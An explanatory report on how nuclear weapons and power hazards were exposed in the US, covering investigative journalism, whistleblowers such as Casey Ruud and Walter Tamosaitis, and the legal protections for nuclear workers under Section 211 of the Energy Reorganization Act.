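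Welsome said that no doctor or nurse had blown the whistle on the experiments. An engineer told Dorn Steele which Hanford reports to request, but Welsome had to work out what to request on her own, which is probably one reason her investigation took six years.

### Why earlier disclosures had little effect

In February 1976 Arthur Kranish, who published a newsletter called Science Trends, came across a study done for the AEC that mentioned the 18 patients, and he printed the story. Newsweek and the United Press International news agency followed it up, and then interest died. In 1981 Mother Jones magazine reported on a different experiment, in which doctors at an Oak Ridge clinic had exposed at least 89 cancer patients to large doses of radiation. Albert Gore, then a congressman, held hearings, but his subcommittee concluded that the doctors could not be held responsible.

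Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts released a much fuller account in October 1986. His subcommittee's staff had spent two years obtaining and reviewing DOE's records. Their report, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), covered 31 experiments on about 695 people. Researchers had X-rayed prisoners' testicles and injected elderly people with radium or thorium. The 18 plutonium patients included a five-year-old, and one patient received 98 times the amount then considered permissible in a worker's body. In a letter published with *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens* (House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, 1986), Markey urged DOE to find the subjects, study their health and compensate them.

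The staff had also found a June 1983 DOE memo warning that the question of informed consent, "if raised, will be difficult to deal with". DOE officials had therefore known about this problem for at least three years.

The report did not name the plutonium patients. According to the staff, the AEC had found evidence of consent for only one of them, the one injected after the agency took over in 1947. His doctors had written in his hospital record that they had properly informed him that the injection was experimental. The date identifies him as Allen, who Welsome says had no idea what they were giving him. The doctors had an interest in writing that note, so it cannot settle whether they properly informed him. But nobody could compare the note with Allen's account until a reporter had found out who he was.

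It is also unclear what officials told Allen later. The staff wrote that surviving patients did not learn about the plutonium until 1974, which implies that someone told them then. The Nation's *The Plutonium Files* says Allen died knowing nothing about his part in the experiment. Welsome says the scientists who brought him in for more tests in the 1970s told him they wanted to understand why he had survived cancer for so long.

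The Associated Press and Reuters each gave the Markey report about 400 words. The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times printed the AP story on inside pages, and the Washington Post ignored it. The report ran to 95 pages and relied on DOE's own documents, so weak evidence cannot explain the limited coverage.

The people involved gave Puchalla several explanations. Markey said that the press deferred to the government over the nuclear arms race, and that administration officials dismissed his findings as old news. Kranish thought reporters were wary of Markey because he liked publicity. Markey had also released several other reports in the weeks before a congressional election, so this one had to compete with them and the campaign for attention. The New York Times had run a short item on the experiments the day before the report came out, which probably hurt coverage too. Markey had an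 obvious reason to blame the administration rather than his own timing, but Robert Alvarez, who had brought the subject to the subcommittee in 1984, also thought the Cold War had discouraged coverage.

### Named victims or a cabinet secretary

Welsome's series gave readers named people to care about, but that alone does not explain her success, because the series drew little attention when it first appeared. She expected the phones to ring all day but got no calls until that night, when the AP rang to ask about the five families. The AP sent out a 400-word story, which the New York Times ran on page 30. The Los Angeles Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post ran nothing. Even the Albuquerque Journal, the city's larger paper, ignored the series for weeks.

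Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, had already arranged a press conference for 7 December to announce that she would declassify many of DOE's records. Her chief of staff, Dan Reicher, had campaigned against nuclear power and weapons in the 1980s. He showed her the series, and she decided to mention the injections at the press conference. She did so only briefly, but Karen MacPherson, the Tribune's Washington correspondent, pressed her for more, and other reporters then took notice. Over the next few days the story was on the network news and the front pages of the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times.

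The timing suggests that O'Leary mattered more than the names in getting national attention. She condemned the experiments, promised to release more records and pledged to "right the wrongs" done to the victims. Her promises gave reporters something to follow up. Official confirmation alone does not explain the attention, because the government had prepared a fact sheet on the injections in February 1976 and Markey had worked from documents that DOE supplied. Alvarez, who by then worked for DOE, told Puchalla that newspapers rarely cover an issue heavily until a prestigious figure in government or science has made it legitimate.

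The names still mattered, because O'Leary might not have mentioned the injections at all without Welsome's series. They also gave other reporters families to interview. The end of the Cold War probably helped too, by making officials more willing to open files and editors more willing to print what was in them. One case is not enough to separate these causes, but most likely Welsome's reporting prompted O'Leary to speak, and her statement persuaded the national press to pay attention.

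President Clinton then appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. According to Welsome, the families of the plutonium patients eventually received an average of $400,000 each. O'Leary refused to release the other 13 names, although reporters later identified several more patients. The Advisory Committee published its final report on 3 October 1995, the day of the O. J. Simpson murder verdict, and Welsome recalled that nobody noticed it.

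### The 2017 investigation of Los Alamos

In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos, the New Mexico weapons laboratory that makes plutonium cores for warheads, lined up eight plutonium rods on a table to photograph them. Putting the rods so close together risked a chain reaction and a deadly burst of radiation. A supervisor ordered a technician to move them apart. This also broke the rules. Everyone should have left the room, because hands reflect neutrons and make a chain reaction more likely.

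The laboratory did not announce the incident. Almost all the engineers responsible for preventing such accidents then resigned, and in 2013 the laboratory shut down its main plutonium operations, some for nearly four years. Few people outside the weapons complex knew why until June 2017, when the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, published *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll*.

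Welsome had searched for individuals, but reporters at the Center for Public Integrity looked for a pattern. The Center's *How we got this story* (2017) explains that they built two databases covering ten weapons sites over ten years, one listing the profits DOE paid its contractors and the other its enforcement actions after safety and security incidents. The comparison suggested that serious accidents cost the companies little. The reporters also found more than 40 reports from 2005 to 2016 that criticised the laboratory's precautions against chain reactions. In 2015 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had proposed a fine of more than half a million dollars and then dropped it. Many of the documents were unclassified, but DOE had published few of them, and the Center had to file ten FOIA requests.

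*Scrutiny intensifies over safety at US nuclear weapons lab* (Bryan, 2017) quotes a memo in which Los Alamos managers told staff that outsiders were advancing a "misleading narrative" and that the plutonium facility had been through more than a dozen independent reviews. Frank Klotz, the head of the NNSA, said his agency had withheld more than $82 million from contractors between 2013 and 2016 over safety and operational problems. By comparison, the Center calculated that the contractors had earned more than $2 billion in profit over a decade.

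The laboratory's director and the top NNSA official at the site both announced their retirements soon after the articles appeared. The coverage may have contributed, but DOE had already decided in 2016 not to extend the contract of the companies running the laboratory, partly because of the same safety lapses.

Publicity also led officials to try to restrict the information reporters had used. The series drew on published reports by the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. In October 2017, Klotz privately asked the board to end public access to the staff reports, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Energy undersecretary wants nuclear safety reports hidden from public*. He argued that workers would stop telling the board about unsafe conditions if this led to press coverage that embarrassed their employers.

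His concern was reasonable, since the board depends on workers being willing to talk. But the board's reports did not name workers, and officials familiar with the reports told the Center that publishing them improved safety because contractors hated public criticism. A board member drafted a proposal to replace the weekly and monthly reports with unpublished oral briefings. He withdrew it on 19 October, the day the Center revealed that the board's chairman had secretly urged the Trump administration to abolish the board.

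### Safety rules changed without notice

Reporting can also expose a change in the rules before anything goes wrong. Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026) describes a May 2025 executive order that told DOE to set up a programme for experimental reactors, aiming to have three running by 4 July 2026. Private companies would build the reactors, but DOE rather than the NRC would oversee their safety. DOE sets many of its safety requirements through internal directives called orders, which it can change without public comment.

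In *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that DOE had rewritten these orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. He obtained more than a dozen of the new orders, compared them with the previous versions and asked outside experts to review the changes. DOE had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total.

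The changes in wording are more informative about danger than the page count, because a shorter rule may simply be clearer. The old order prohibited most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, while the new one says they "should be avoided". DOE also removed the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which obliges operators to go below the legal limit where they reasonably can. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that this requirement was worth reconsidering because operators had often applied it too strictly. But she thought the public should have had the chance to discuss the changes.

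DOE said it had shared early copies with the companies as part of an "iterative effort". The copies NPR had seen were not marked as drafts and had the word "Approved" on their covers. A month after the story, DOE posted the orders on a public website and said so in its reply to NPR's FOIA request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

This disclosure came much faster than that of the plutonium injections. Judging by the orders, DOE appears to have begun removing the exposure requirement by August 2025, about five months before Brumfiel's story. But DOE published the new rules without withdrawing them, and the companies kept building. In July 2026 Nuclear News reported that the NRC was also proposing, this time publicly, to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" wording.

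### Sources, money and exaggeration

Officials can often cut reporters off from the people and documents they depend on. When the government and its contractors learned that the Center had asked some federal employees to record their views for a radio programme, the employees' superiors told them to take no more calls from the Center's reporters. Documents can partly make up for the loss of such sources, but insiders are hard to replace. Journalists who investigated nuclear plants in Illinois told the Society of Environmental Journalists that current and former agency employees carried more weight with readers than anti-nuclear groups did. The journalists could check everything these employees told them against public documents, but the plants' operator still tried to discredit the findings.

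This work also takes a lot of time and staff. While Welsome investigated the plutonium patients, the Tribune's small staff had to cover her other subjects, and she later said the story "almost crushed the little paper". The Tribune closed in 2008. The Los Alamos investigation took a year, and one of its FOIA requests was still in court two and a half years after the Center filed it.

Even a newspaper that can afford investigative reporting may not reach enough readers to force officials to act. The Tribune sold at most about 40,000 copies a day. The Center for Public Integrity avoided this problem by publishing its Los Alamos articles jointly with the Washington Post, USA Today and many regional papers. The newsrooms that investigated radioactive waste in St Louis in 2023 went further and put their files online in searchable form, as MuckRock's *Read the thousands of documents journalists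 used to investigate St. Louis radioactive waste* explains.

Reporters who have worked hard to draw attention to a hazard may also be tempted to exaggerate it. The Nation claimed that the injections condemned all but one of the 18 patients to a "slow, painful death", although the Markey report had already shown that five of the patients lived more than 20 years. Many of the others died sooner, but doctors had chosen patients they expected to die within ten years, so the early deaths do not show that plutonium killed them.

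The Center wrote in its summary that technicians at Los Alamos "nearly caused a runaway nuclear chain reaction", but according to a caption in the same article, a chain reaction would have required a few more rods. The incident was still serious, and officials privately called it the most dangerous of its kind at the facility in years. But a reader who saw only the summary would not know how much margin was left, and such vague wording makes it easier for a laboratory to dismiss the rest of a well-documented story.

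## Workers who reported hazards

Most of the nuclear workers who became known as whistleblowers first told a manager. When managers did nothing, the information reached a regulator, a legislator or a reporter, and the worker's career then suffered. These cases probably make internal reporting look less effective than it was, because outsiders rarely hear about workers whose managers fix the problem. They are better evidence of what happened after managers refused to act.

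Casey Ruud, the Rockwell auditor at Hanford, left the fullest record. His audits were in the company's files, DOE checked them, and Labor Department judges later examined how his employers treated him.

### Casey Ruud's audits

Ruud came to Hanford in April 1985 to check whether contractors were following safety and security rules. In 1986 he audited PUREX and the neighbouring plant that turned its plutonium into metal. He found that workers were shipping nuclear material without authorisation and storing some of it in ways that could start a chain reaction. Inventories were incomplete, and staff had altered equipment without recording the changes, so an emergency crew might have relied on the wrong blueprints. The Los Angeles Times obtained his report from a source in Congress.

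The audits also covered the seals that show whether anyone has opened a container of plutonium. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DOE Delays Restart of Plutonium Production*, some containers had no seals, unauthorised people could get seals, and workers sometimes attached them without the required witness.

A. Clegg Crawford, Rockwell's assistant general manager, wrote to colleagues that he was "mad as hell" about the problems, but the company kept the plants running.

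The Los Angeles Times' *Documents Show Boundaries at Nuclear Waste Dump Are Foggy* describes another Rockwell audit from the same period, which a manager weakened without suppressing it. The auditors discovered that a fence meant to enclose a nuclear waste burial ground cut across it. The site's manager downgraded this from a "finding", which meant the auditors had proved it, to an undocumented "observation". The head of safety audits objected and produced a 1961 memo that supported the auditors. The public learned of the dispute only when DOE released the papers under FOIA that autumn.

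On 29 September 1986, workers transferred a concentrated plutonium solution into a tank without disconnecting a pipe that led to a second tank. Six closed valves kept the solution out of that tank, where it could have started a chain reaction. The Seattle Times began publishing its stories about Hanford on 4 October, according to IRE, an organisation of investigative journalists. DOE closed both plants on 8 October.

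The timing suggests that the stories contributed to the closure, since Rockwell had kept the audits from DOE. But DOE was also alarmed by the error with the pipe. Michael Lawrence, DOE's manager at Hanford, said he ordered the closure because a review had found Rockwell's procedures and discipline deficient, not because of that one incident. The audits and the error probably reinforced each other as reasons for the closure.

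Accounts conflict on who leaked the audits. In late 1986, Ruud said that someone else had leaked them and that he had commented only after they became public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl, Violations Cited : Tarnished Nuclear Image Dismays Hanford Workers*. The Seattle Times' *Whistle-Blower Becomes Watchdog* (1994) says that Ruud gave the paper his information after his managers ignored him. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Casey Ruud v. Westinghouse Hanford Company* (1997) also says he contacted the media when contractors ignored his advice to stop work, but doesn't give a date or name a newspaper. The later version seems more likely because Ruud still worked at Hanford in 1986 and had good reason to deny being the source. Alternatively, he may have talked to reporters while a colleague gave them the documents.

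DOE asked Ruud to advise the team that investigated his findings. After seven weeks, the team concluded that his audits were accurate and should have led Rockwell to shut the plants. It also found outdated wiring diagrams that could have led to an accident. Rockwell fired three middle managers, demoted two others and reassigned a sixth. DOE expected the closure to cut that year's planned plutonium production by a quarter.

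But the team found no evidence that anyone had stolen plutonium, and it concluded that the plants had not threatened public safety. Ruud refused to sign the report. He thought it was accurate but incomplete, and said nobody could call the plants safe without an independent review of their design. He also objected that DOE had let Rockwell read and correct the report. The team's leader, Michael Karol, replied that the company's corrections had not changed the findings. By then Rockwell also accepted the audits, so the remaining disagreement was about how dangerous the lapses were.

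### What happened to Ruud

The engineer who tipped off Karen Dorn Steele about PUREX in 1984 stayed anonymous, but Ruud's identity was well known at Hanford. About 14,000 of the 100,000 people in the neighbouring towns worked at the site. Sam Volpentest, who promoted local industry, said he did not care for "stool pigeons" and asked why the public should know about audits meant for management. High Country News reports that loyal Hanford workers shunned Ruud and his family.

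Westinghouse soon replaced Rockwell, and Ruud moved to a project to study whether to bury nuclear waste in the rock under Hanford. In October 1987 he and James Simpkin, a quality inspector, testified before a House subcommittee. Westinghouse laid Ruud off the following February. Its explanation was plausible, because Congress had cancelled the burial project and several hundred other people were losing their jobs. The company also blamed his poor relations with his supervisor on his "arrogance and insubordination".

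In May 1988 the Labor Department found that Westinghouse had retaliated against Ruud and ordered the company to reinstate him with back pay. After a second hearing that month, Westinghouse offered him two jobs, then made the offers conditional on his dropping his claims. In 1997 the department's review board upheld a judge's findings that Ruud's supervisor had harassed him and that Westinghouse had refused to give him auditing jobs because of his testimony.

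The two sides settled that July, but the agreement barred Ruud from discussing safety at Westinghouse with anyone unless he received a subpoena. DOE had the clause removed within weeks, and the board later ruled that including it had been unlawful retaliation in itself.

Simpkin had always received outstanding ratings, but after the hearing Westinghouse gave him a written reprimand that DOE later found unjustified. The company kept him employed but screened his mail and telephone calls, took him off the job of correcting problems and gave him no other work.

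Ruud next went to work for a firm that taught environmental rules at Savannah River, which Westinghouse also ran. In 1990 Westinghouse stopped him from teaching there and refused to let him on to the site without an escort. In January 1991 it gave him five minutes to leave, and an armed guard escorted him out. With Ruud and the other outside instructors removed, Westinghouse employees would teach DOE's auditors how to inspect Westinghouse. The site's general counsel, Joseph Wise, had been Westinghouse's general counsel at Hanford. The judge found that Westinghouse's treatment of Ruud at Savannah River was also retaliation, but the board sent that part of the case back so that Westinghouse could answer it, so the finding was not final.

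### An overseer at Hanford

Ruud had worked for Washington State's Department of Ecology since June 1991. In 1994 the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) borrowed him to oversee how Westinghouse managed Hanford's underground tanks of radioactive waste. A senior DOE official had said publicly that hiring him would help prove DOE was willing to work with whistleblowers.

Ruud worked with John Brodeur, a geophysicist who had also reported problems at Hanford. The Spokesman-Review's *Cracks In Hanford's Clean Bill Of Health* reports that in 1995 they found radioactive caesium at least 130 feet below some of the oldest tanks. Hanford's managers had long said that leaks stayed near the surface. Some managers reasonably suggested that the caesium had trickled down the test holes. DOE appointed a panel of outside scientists, who had two new holes drilled and ruled out that explanation. In December 1996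 the panel called the results of DOE's computer models "entirely unreliable".

Ruud now had official authority over a contractor, but he could not control what DOE told others about his findings. In January 1996 he wrote a memo for Senator John Glenn, and someone changed it without his approval to say that the caesium was still 85 feet above the water table. The test hole had stopped at 130 feet with caesium at the bottom, so nobody knew how much deeper it went.

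Ruud lost the post after Hazel O'Leary left office as Secretary of Energy. Jackson Kinzer, who ran DOE's tank programme, credited Ruud with drawing attention to the leaks but said the technical work needed "someone with more education". Ruud's successor was a geologist. Ruud returned to the state agency and later resigned, saying that it also failed to protect employees who raised safety concerns. By the time High Country News wrote about him, he was running a small brewery. His legal battles had lasted more than 14 years, and he had reportedly received a settlement worth about two years' pay.

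High Country News calls Ruud's disclosures a "fatal blow" to plutonium production at Hanford, which ended in 1988. This probably gives him too much credit, because the N Reactor, which made the fuel that PUREX processed, had shut down after the Chernobyl accident.

### Silkwood, Parks, Galatis and Sugaoka

Ruud worked at a site whose owner regulated itself. Workers at commercial nuclear plants could go to a separate regulator, but it did not always help them.

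Karen Silkwood was a laboratory technician at a plant in Oklahoma where Kerr-McGee, an energy company, made plutonium fuel. In September 1974 she and other union representatives told the Atomic Energy Commission that the company was exposing workers to contamination and falsifying quality checks on fuel rods. That November, tests found plutonium on her body and in her flat. She died on 13 November when her car left the road as she drove to meet a New York Times reporter.

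Karen Silkwood died in a car crash in 1974 on her way to meet a reporter. Colleagues said she was bringing documents, but nobody found them. The police concluded that she had fallen asleep, while an investigator hired by her union thought another car had hit hers from behind. The source of her plutonium contamination is also disputed. Her employer, Kerr-McGee, argued that she had contaminated herself, but a jury found the company liable in 1979. It settled with her family in 1986 for $1.38 million without admitting fault. Atomic Energy Commission investigators confirmed some of the union's complaints about the plant where she worked, which closed in 1975.

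Richard Parks, an engineer with the construction company Bechtel, was helping to clean up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Managers wanted to lift off the top of the reactor vessel with a crane that had been damaged in the 1979 accident. Parks objected to his managers and to NRC staff that the required tests and checks were being bypassed, and in March 1983 he went public. Bechtel then suspended him. The company denied retaliating, but a Labor Department investigator found in his favour, and the NRC confirmed that staff had bypassed safety procedures. The crane lifted the vessel head safely in July 1984, but this was after a load test, and Parks had objected to using it without proper testing.

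At the Millstone power station in Connecticut, the engineer George Galatis discovered that the operator, Northeast Utilities, was moving all of a reactor's fuel into its storage pool at once during refuelling. The pool's safety analysis did not cover routinely adding that much heat. Galatis tried for about two years to persuade his managers, then went to the NRC and learned that its staff had known about the practice for years. Northeast Utilities said that the practice was safe and that other plants did the same. Time magazine put Galatis on its cover in March 1996. All three Millstone reactors were soon out of service, and the one he had complained about never restarted. Galatis said that colleagues had shunned him, and he later left the industry.

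Kei Sugaoka, an inspector for General Electric, saw cracks in a steam dryer at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station in 1989. He said he was told to edit them out of a video of the inspection. General Electric laid him off in 1998, and in 2000 he wrote to the Japanese regulator. The regulator gave his name to the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and relied heavily on TEPCO to look into his claims. The public heard nothing until August 2002, when TEPCO admitted falsifying records. Its president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut for checks. TEPCO maintained that the cracks had not made the reactors unsafe.

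Sugaoka no longer had a job in the industry to lose, but an employee still working at the plant would have been at much greater risk once TEPCO knew their name.

### Hanford's waste treatment plant

Years after Ruud's audits, DOE was paying Bechtel to build a plant at Hanford that would turn the waste in the underground tanks into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer with more than 40 years' experience, managed research for the project at URS, the main subcontractor. Tamosaitis (2011), in *Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors*, told a Senate subcommittee that the plant might not stir the thick waste well enough. If it did not, plutonium could settle and start a chain reaction, or hydrogen could build up and explode. The equipment would be sealed in radioactive rooms, so engineers would find it very hard to correct the design once the plant was running.

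Bechtel stood to earn about $5 million if DOE agreed that it had resolved the mixing problem by 30 June 2010, and nothing if it missed the deadline. As the deadline arrived, Tamosaitis submitted a list of nearly 50 unresolved issues, most of them about mixing. Type Investigations (2014) quotes an email of 1 July in which Frank Russo, Bechtel's top manager on the project, told Bill Gay of URS that "Walt is killing us". Gay replied, "He will be gone tomorrow." The next morning a manager took Tamosaitis's badge and sent him home. URS later gave him a basement office with two photocopiers and almost nothing to do.

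He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board two weeks after his removal. In December 2010 the board issued findings that, by his account, confirmed all his concerns about mixing and added others. In June 2011 it also found that the project discouraged technical dissent, especially when dissent threatened the schedule or budget. DOE disputed this at first, citing its own review, which had reached a fairly positive conclusion but also found that some workers feared retaliation.

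The companies gave several explanations for removing Tamosaitis, including that his job was finished, that he had performed badly and that he had upset important people with an email. He said nobody had ever shown him evidence of poor performance. Gay wrote in another email that DOE's project director, Dale Knutson, had initiated the removal, but Knutson denied under oath that he had been involved.

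URS laid Tamosaitis off in 2013. Northwest News Network's *Let Go Hanford Whistleblower Readies For Upcoming Court Battles* (2013) reports that the company attributed the layoff to tight budgets and said it encouraged employees to raise safety concerns. After an appeal court revived his lawsuit against URS, he settled it in August 2015 for $4.1 million. Type Investigations' *Hanford Whistleblower Vindicated, Receives $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015) treats the settlement as proof that he was right, but the settlement included no admission of wrongdoing, so it cannot prove that. The company still "strongly disagrees" that it retaliated, according to Exchange Monitor (2015), and a court had dismissed his separate suit against Bechtel.

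Donna Busche managed nuclear safety at the same plant, also for URS, and construction required her approval. HeraldNet's *Manager says safety issues are ignored at Hanford* describes her main technical dispute. URS and Bechtel wanted to estimate the probability of hydrogen explosions in the pipes and leave out tens of thousands of safety components where the risk was very small. Busche insisted on the usual standard, which required the design to rule out any explosion that would release radioactivity. Engineers can reasonably disagree about this, since equipment to prevent extremely unlikely accidents costs money and may do little for safety.

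She also alleged that officials from both companies had asked her to alter her testimony to the safety board in 2010, and that URS had later told her to stop putting safety concerns in writing. Bechtel said it had reviewed her complaint and found no basis for it. *Hanford Contractor Fires Prominent Whistleblower* (King) reports that URS fired her in February 2014 for "unprofessional conduct". URS denied retaliating. King (2014) reports in *Hanford Whistleblower Investigation Folds With Few Available Documents* that a seven-month federal investigation into the firing was inconclusive.

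By then other workers had good reason to hesitate to speak up. In a 2012 DOE survey of 140 Hanford workers, only 30 per cent felt they could openly challenge management's decisions. The following year Ernest Moniz, the Secretary of Energy, agreed to meet some of the site's whistleblowers in private. According to Tom Carpenter, a lawyer who helped them, DOE revealed their names beforehand, and two of the six dropped out.

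### What made a report believable

As with Hanford's monitoring reports, written evidence helped most when the employer had produced it. Rockwell had hired Ruud to write his audits, and they were specific enough for DOE to check item by item. Silkwood's allegations about fuel rods were harder to assess without the papers she was said to be carrying. An instruction like the one Busche described, to stop writing concerns down, would leave a later investigator with only her word against her managers'.

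Technical rank helped workers get a hearing. The safety board's chairman publicly called Tamosaitis a credible witness before the board had investigated his claims. But rank could not settle a technical argument, because the companies had senior engineers too, and High Country News found experts on both sides of every Hanford case. This also makes workers' reports hard for journalists to assess. Craig Welch, who covered the treatment plant for the Seattle Times, says in IRE's *Behind the Story* (2012) that the documents were all public, and that the hard part was working out which ones were important and whether the employees' complaints justified a big story. Rank could also be used against a worker who was right. DOE replaced Ruud with a better-qualified geologist only months after outside scientists had confirmed what Ruud and Brodeur found under the tanks.

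Confirmation from outsiders was the most persuasive, especially when they could collect new evidence. Scientists drilled new holes beneath Hanford's tanks and settled an argument that Ruud and Brodeur could not have won by repeating their claims. Even an inspector within DOE could help. In 1978 Stephen Stalos, who monitored the tanks for Rockwell, resigned and accused managers of hiding leaks. The department's inspector general confirmed many of his charges, but took 13 months to do so.

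Confirming a hazard does not prove that an employer punished someone for reporting it. Westinghouse fired Brodeur in 1992 after he drew a pistol on a motorist who had followed him into a car park. The police saw nothing wrong with what he did, but the company said he had broken its rules of conduct. Congress's auditors later supported his criticism of how Hanford monitored its leaks, but they could not determine whether Westinghouse would have fired another employee for the same act.

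## Legal protection for nuclear whistleblowers

Ruud and Tamosaitis both took their complaints of retaliation to the Labor Department. The main statute for such claims, Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, became law on 6 November 1978, four years after Karen Silkwood's death. The original version had large gaps, and although Congress closed most of them in 1992 and 2005, workers still rarely win a ruling.

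### Whom and what Section 211 covers

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates the claims. The law's current text, in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, covers companies that hold or have applied for a licence to run a nuclear plant, along with their contractors and subcontractors. It also covers the NRC, DOE and most of DOE's contractors, but not those working on the Navy's reactors.

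These employers may not dismiss workers, or give them worse pay or conditions, for protected acts. Workers are protected if they tell their employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, or refuse to do something illegal after pointing out that it is illegal. They are also protected if they testify before Congress or at a federal or state proceeding on nuclear law, or if they start or help with such a proceeding. The list ends with a general phrase about other actions that carry out the law's purposes. It does not mention reporters, so a worker who goes straight to a newspaper has to argue that the general phrase covers this. Workers who deliberately cause a violation without instructions from their employer lose their protection.

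The clause on telling an employer refers to violations, not dangers. This probably matters little at a commercial reactor, because the NRC has so many rules that most serious hazards involve a violation. It would matter more in an industry with few rules.

Retaliation can fall well short of dismissal. Tamosaitis stayed on his company's payroll after it removed him from the Hanford project, and a trial judge threw out his lawsuit partly for that reason. *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (Berzon, 2014) revived the suit on appeal, holding that a jury could reasonably call his treatment retaliation. He had supervised a $500 million programme and up to 50 people, and after his removal he supervised nobody. He also said he had lost annual bonuses of $30,000 to $100,000.

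### A claim from start to finish

Anna Keller, a hypothetical inspector, checks welds for a contractor at a commercial reactor. On 3 March she emails her supervisor that two welds in a cooling pipe failed inspection but are recorded as sound. On 4 June the contractor lays her off.

Keller has until 1 December, 180 days after the layoff, to complain to the Labor Department. Her complaint can take any form, even oral. She files on 15 September, and the department notifies the NRC, DOE and her employer.

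She first has to make a basic case with four parts:

1. She did something the law protects.
2. Her employer knew or suspected that she had done it.
3. Her employer then treated her worse.
4. The circumstances suggest that her report contributed to the treatment.

The email covers the first two and the layoff covers the third. The fourth is harder to show, because three months passed between the email and the layoff. A message in which her supervisor called her a troublemaker would help. If she cannot make this basic case, OSHA must dismiss her complaint without investigating.

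To win, Keller must prove that her report was a "contributing factor" in the layoff. She does not have to show that it was the main reason or that anyone held a grudge against her. The contractor can still defeat the claim, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have laid her off anyway, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not".

The contractor says it lost work and had to lay off 30 inspectors. If it can produce a layoff list from February with Keller's name on it, it will probably win, because she had not yet sent her email. If managers drew up the list in May and kept less experienced inspectors, it will probably lose, even if its explanation is slightly more plausible than hers.

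If Keller wins, the department must order the contractor to reinstate her with back pay. It can also order compensation for other harm, and she can ask for her legal costs. The department cannot award punitive damages, which are meant to punish an employer rather than compensate a worker.

By law, the department should finish investigating within 30 days and issue an order within 90. Either side can ask for a hearing before one of the department's judges, then appeal to its review board and finally to a federal appeals court. If Keller has no final decision by 15 September of the following year, and has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can start again in a federal district court.

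A whistleblower should be careful about whom she names in her complaint. Tamosaitis added DOE to his in December 2010 and sued it eleven months later. The courts dismissed DOE from the case because it had not been named in the complaint for a full year before he sued.

### How Congress and the courts closed the gaps

The 1978 version of the law protected workers who took part in official proceedings but did not mention those who raised concerns with their employer. Most nuclear whistleblowers go to a manager first, so many could not be sure the law protected them.

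In *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984), the appeals court covering Texas ruled against a quality inspector who had lost his job after reporting defects within his company. It held that the law did not protect him because he had not contacted the government. A year later, in *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock*, another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about an inspector in Kansas. It agreed with an earlier ruling from the western states that quality inspectors carry out the purposes of the law whenever they report a defect. As a result, an inspector who reported a defect only to a manager was protected in Kansas but not in Texas.

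The Texas ruling followed the law's wording more closely, but it gave workers a reason to go to the government before telling their managers, who could often fix a problem fastest.

In 1992, Congress settled whether reports to an employer were protected by adding them to the law's list of protected activities. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* shows that the same amendments raised the burden of proof on employers and renumbered the provision, previously Section 210. Before the change, employers needed to show only that they would probably have acted the same way without the report. Congress also extended the filing deadline from 30 days to 180.

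The 1992 amendments mattered most at the weapons plants. In *Adams v. Dole* (1991), an appeals court held that the main nuclear whistleblower law did not cover employees of a contractor at Savannah River, because DOE owned the plant and it had no NRC licence. Until 1992, the law did not clearly protect nuclear weapons workers, though they could sometimes use similar provisions in environmental laws.

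In 2005 Congress extended the whistleblower law to cover the NRC and DOE as employers, and let workers sue in federal court if the Labor Department had not decided their complaint within a year. According to Berzon, Congress added the right to sue because of "extensive delays" at the department. Tamosaitis used that right in 2011, when the department had still not decided his complaint after more than 13 months.

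The law does not specify whether a worker who goes to court can have a jury. The appeals court held in 2014 that Tamosaitis had a constitutional right to one because he was asking for money. His lawyer said no appeals court had confirmed this right before (ExchangeMonitor, *Case of Hanford Whistleblower Tamosaitis Wrongly Dismissed, Court Says*, 2014). URS asked a larger panel of judges to review the decision. Fletcher's *Appeals Court Declines to Review Jury Trial Decision in Tamosaitis Case* reported in March 2015 that the court had refused, and URS settled that August. The prospect of a jury may have encouraged the company to settle, though the ruling had also weakened its defence. The decision binds only federal courts in the western states, including Washington.

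URS accepted in court that Tamosaitis had suffered retaliation but blamed its customer, Bechtel, which had demanded his removal. The judges also held that a company can be liable for knowingly carrying out a customer's retaliation. Otherwise, a contractor could escape the law by having another company ask for the dismissal.

### The NRC's allegation programme

Section 211 could get Keller her job back, but to get the welds repaired she would go to the NRC. The NRC takes reports of hazards from workers and the public by telephone, in writing or through its inspectors at the plants. Its staff may investigate a report themselves or ask the plant's operator to do so, which is quicker but can leave a company investigating itself.

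Under the law, the NRC and DOE may not use a worker's retaliation complaint as a reason to delay action on a serious hazard the worker reported. They also may not treat the failure of that complaint as evidence that the hazard does not exist.

The NRC can also fine an operator for retaliation, but it cannot give the worker a job or back pay. Its rule, in the version FindLaw reproduces, bars agreements that discourage employees from reporting hazards, including settlements of Section 211 claims. The settlement that barred Ruud from discussing safety at Westinghouse would have broken this rule if the NRC had regulated Hanford.

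According to GAO, the NRC tracks unproven claims of retaliation as well as proven ones, because even a false claim can discourage other workers from speaking up. If NRC staff conclude that employees at a plant are afraid to raise concerns (a "chilled work environment"), the agency writes to the operator and asks how it will respond. It publishes the letter so that workers know the agency is aware of the problem.

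At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, the number of reports to the NRC rose from 4 in 2023 to 21 in 2024, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. The NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* says staff confirmed a chilled work environment in the plant's operations department.

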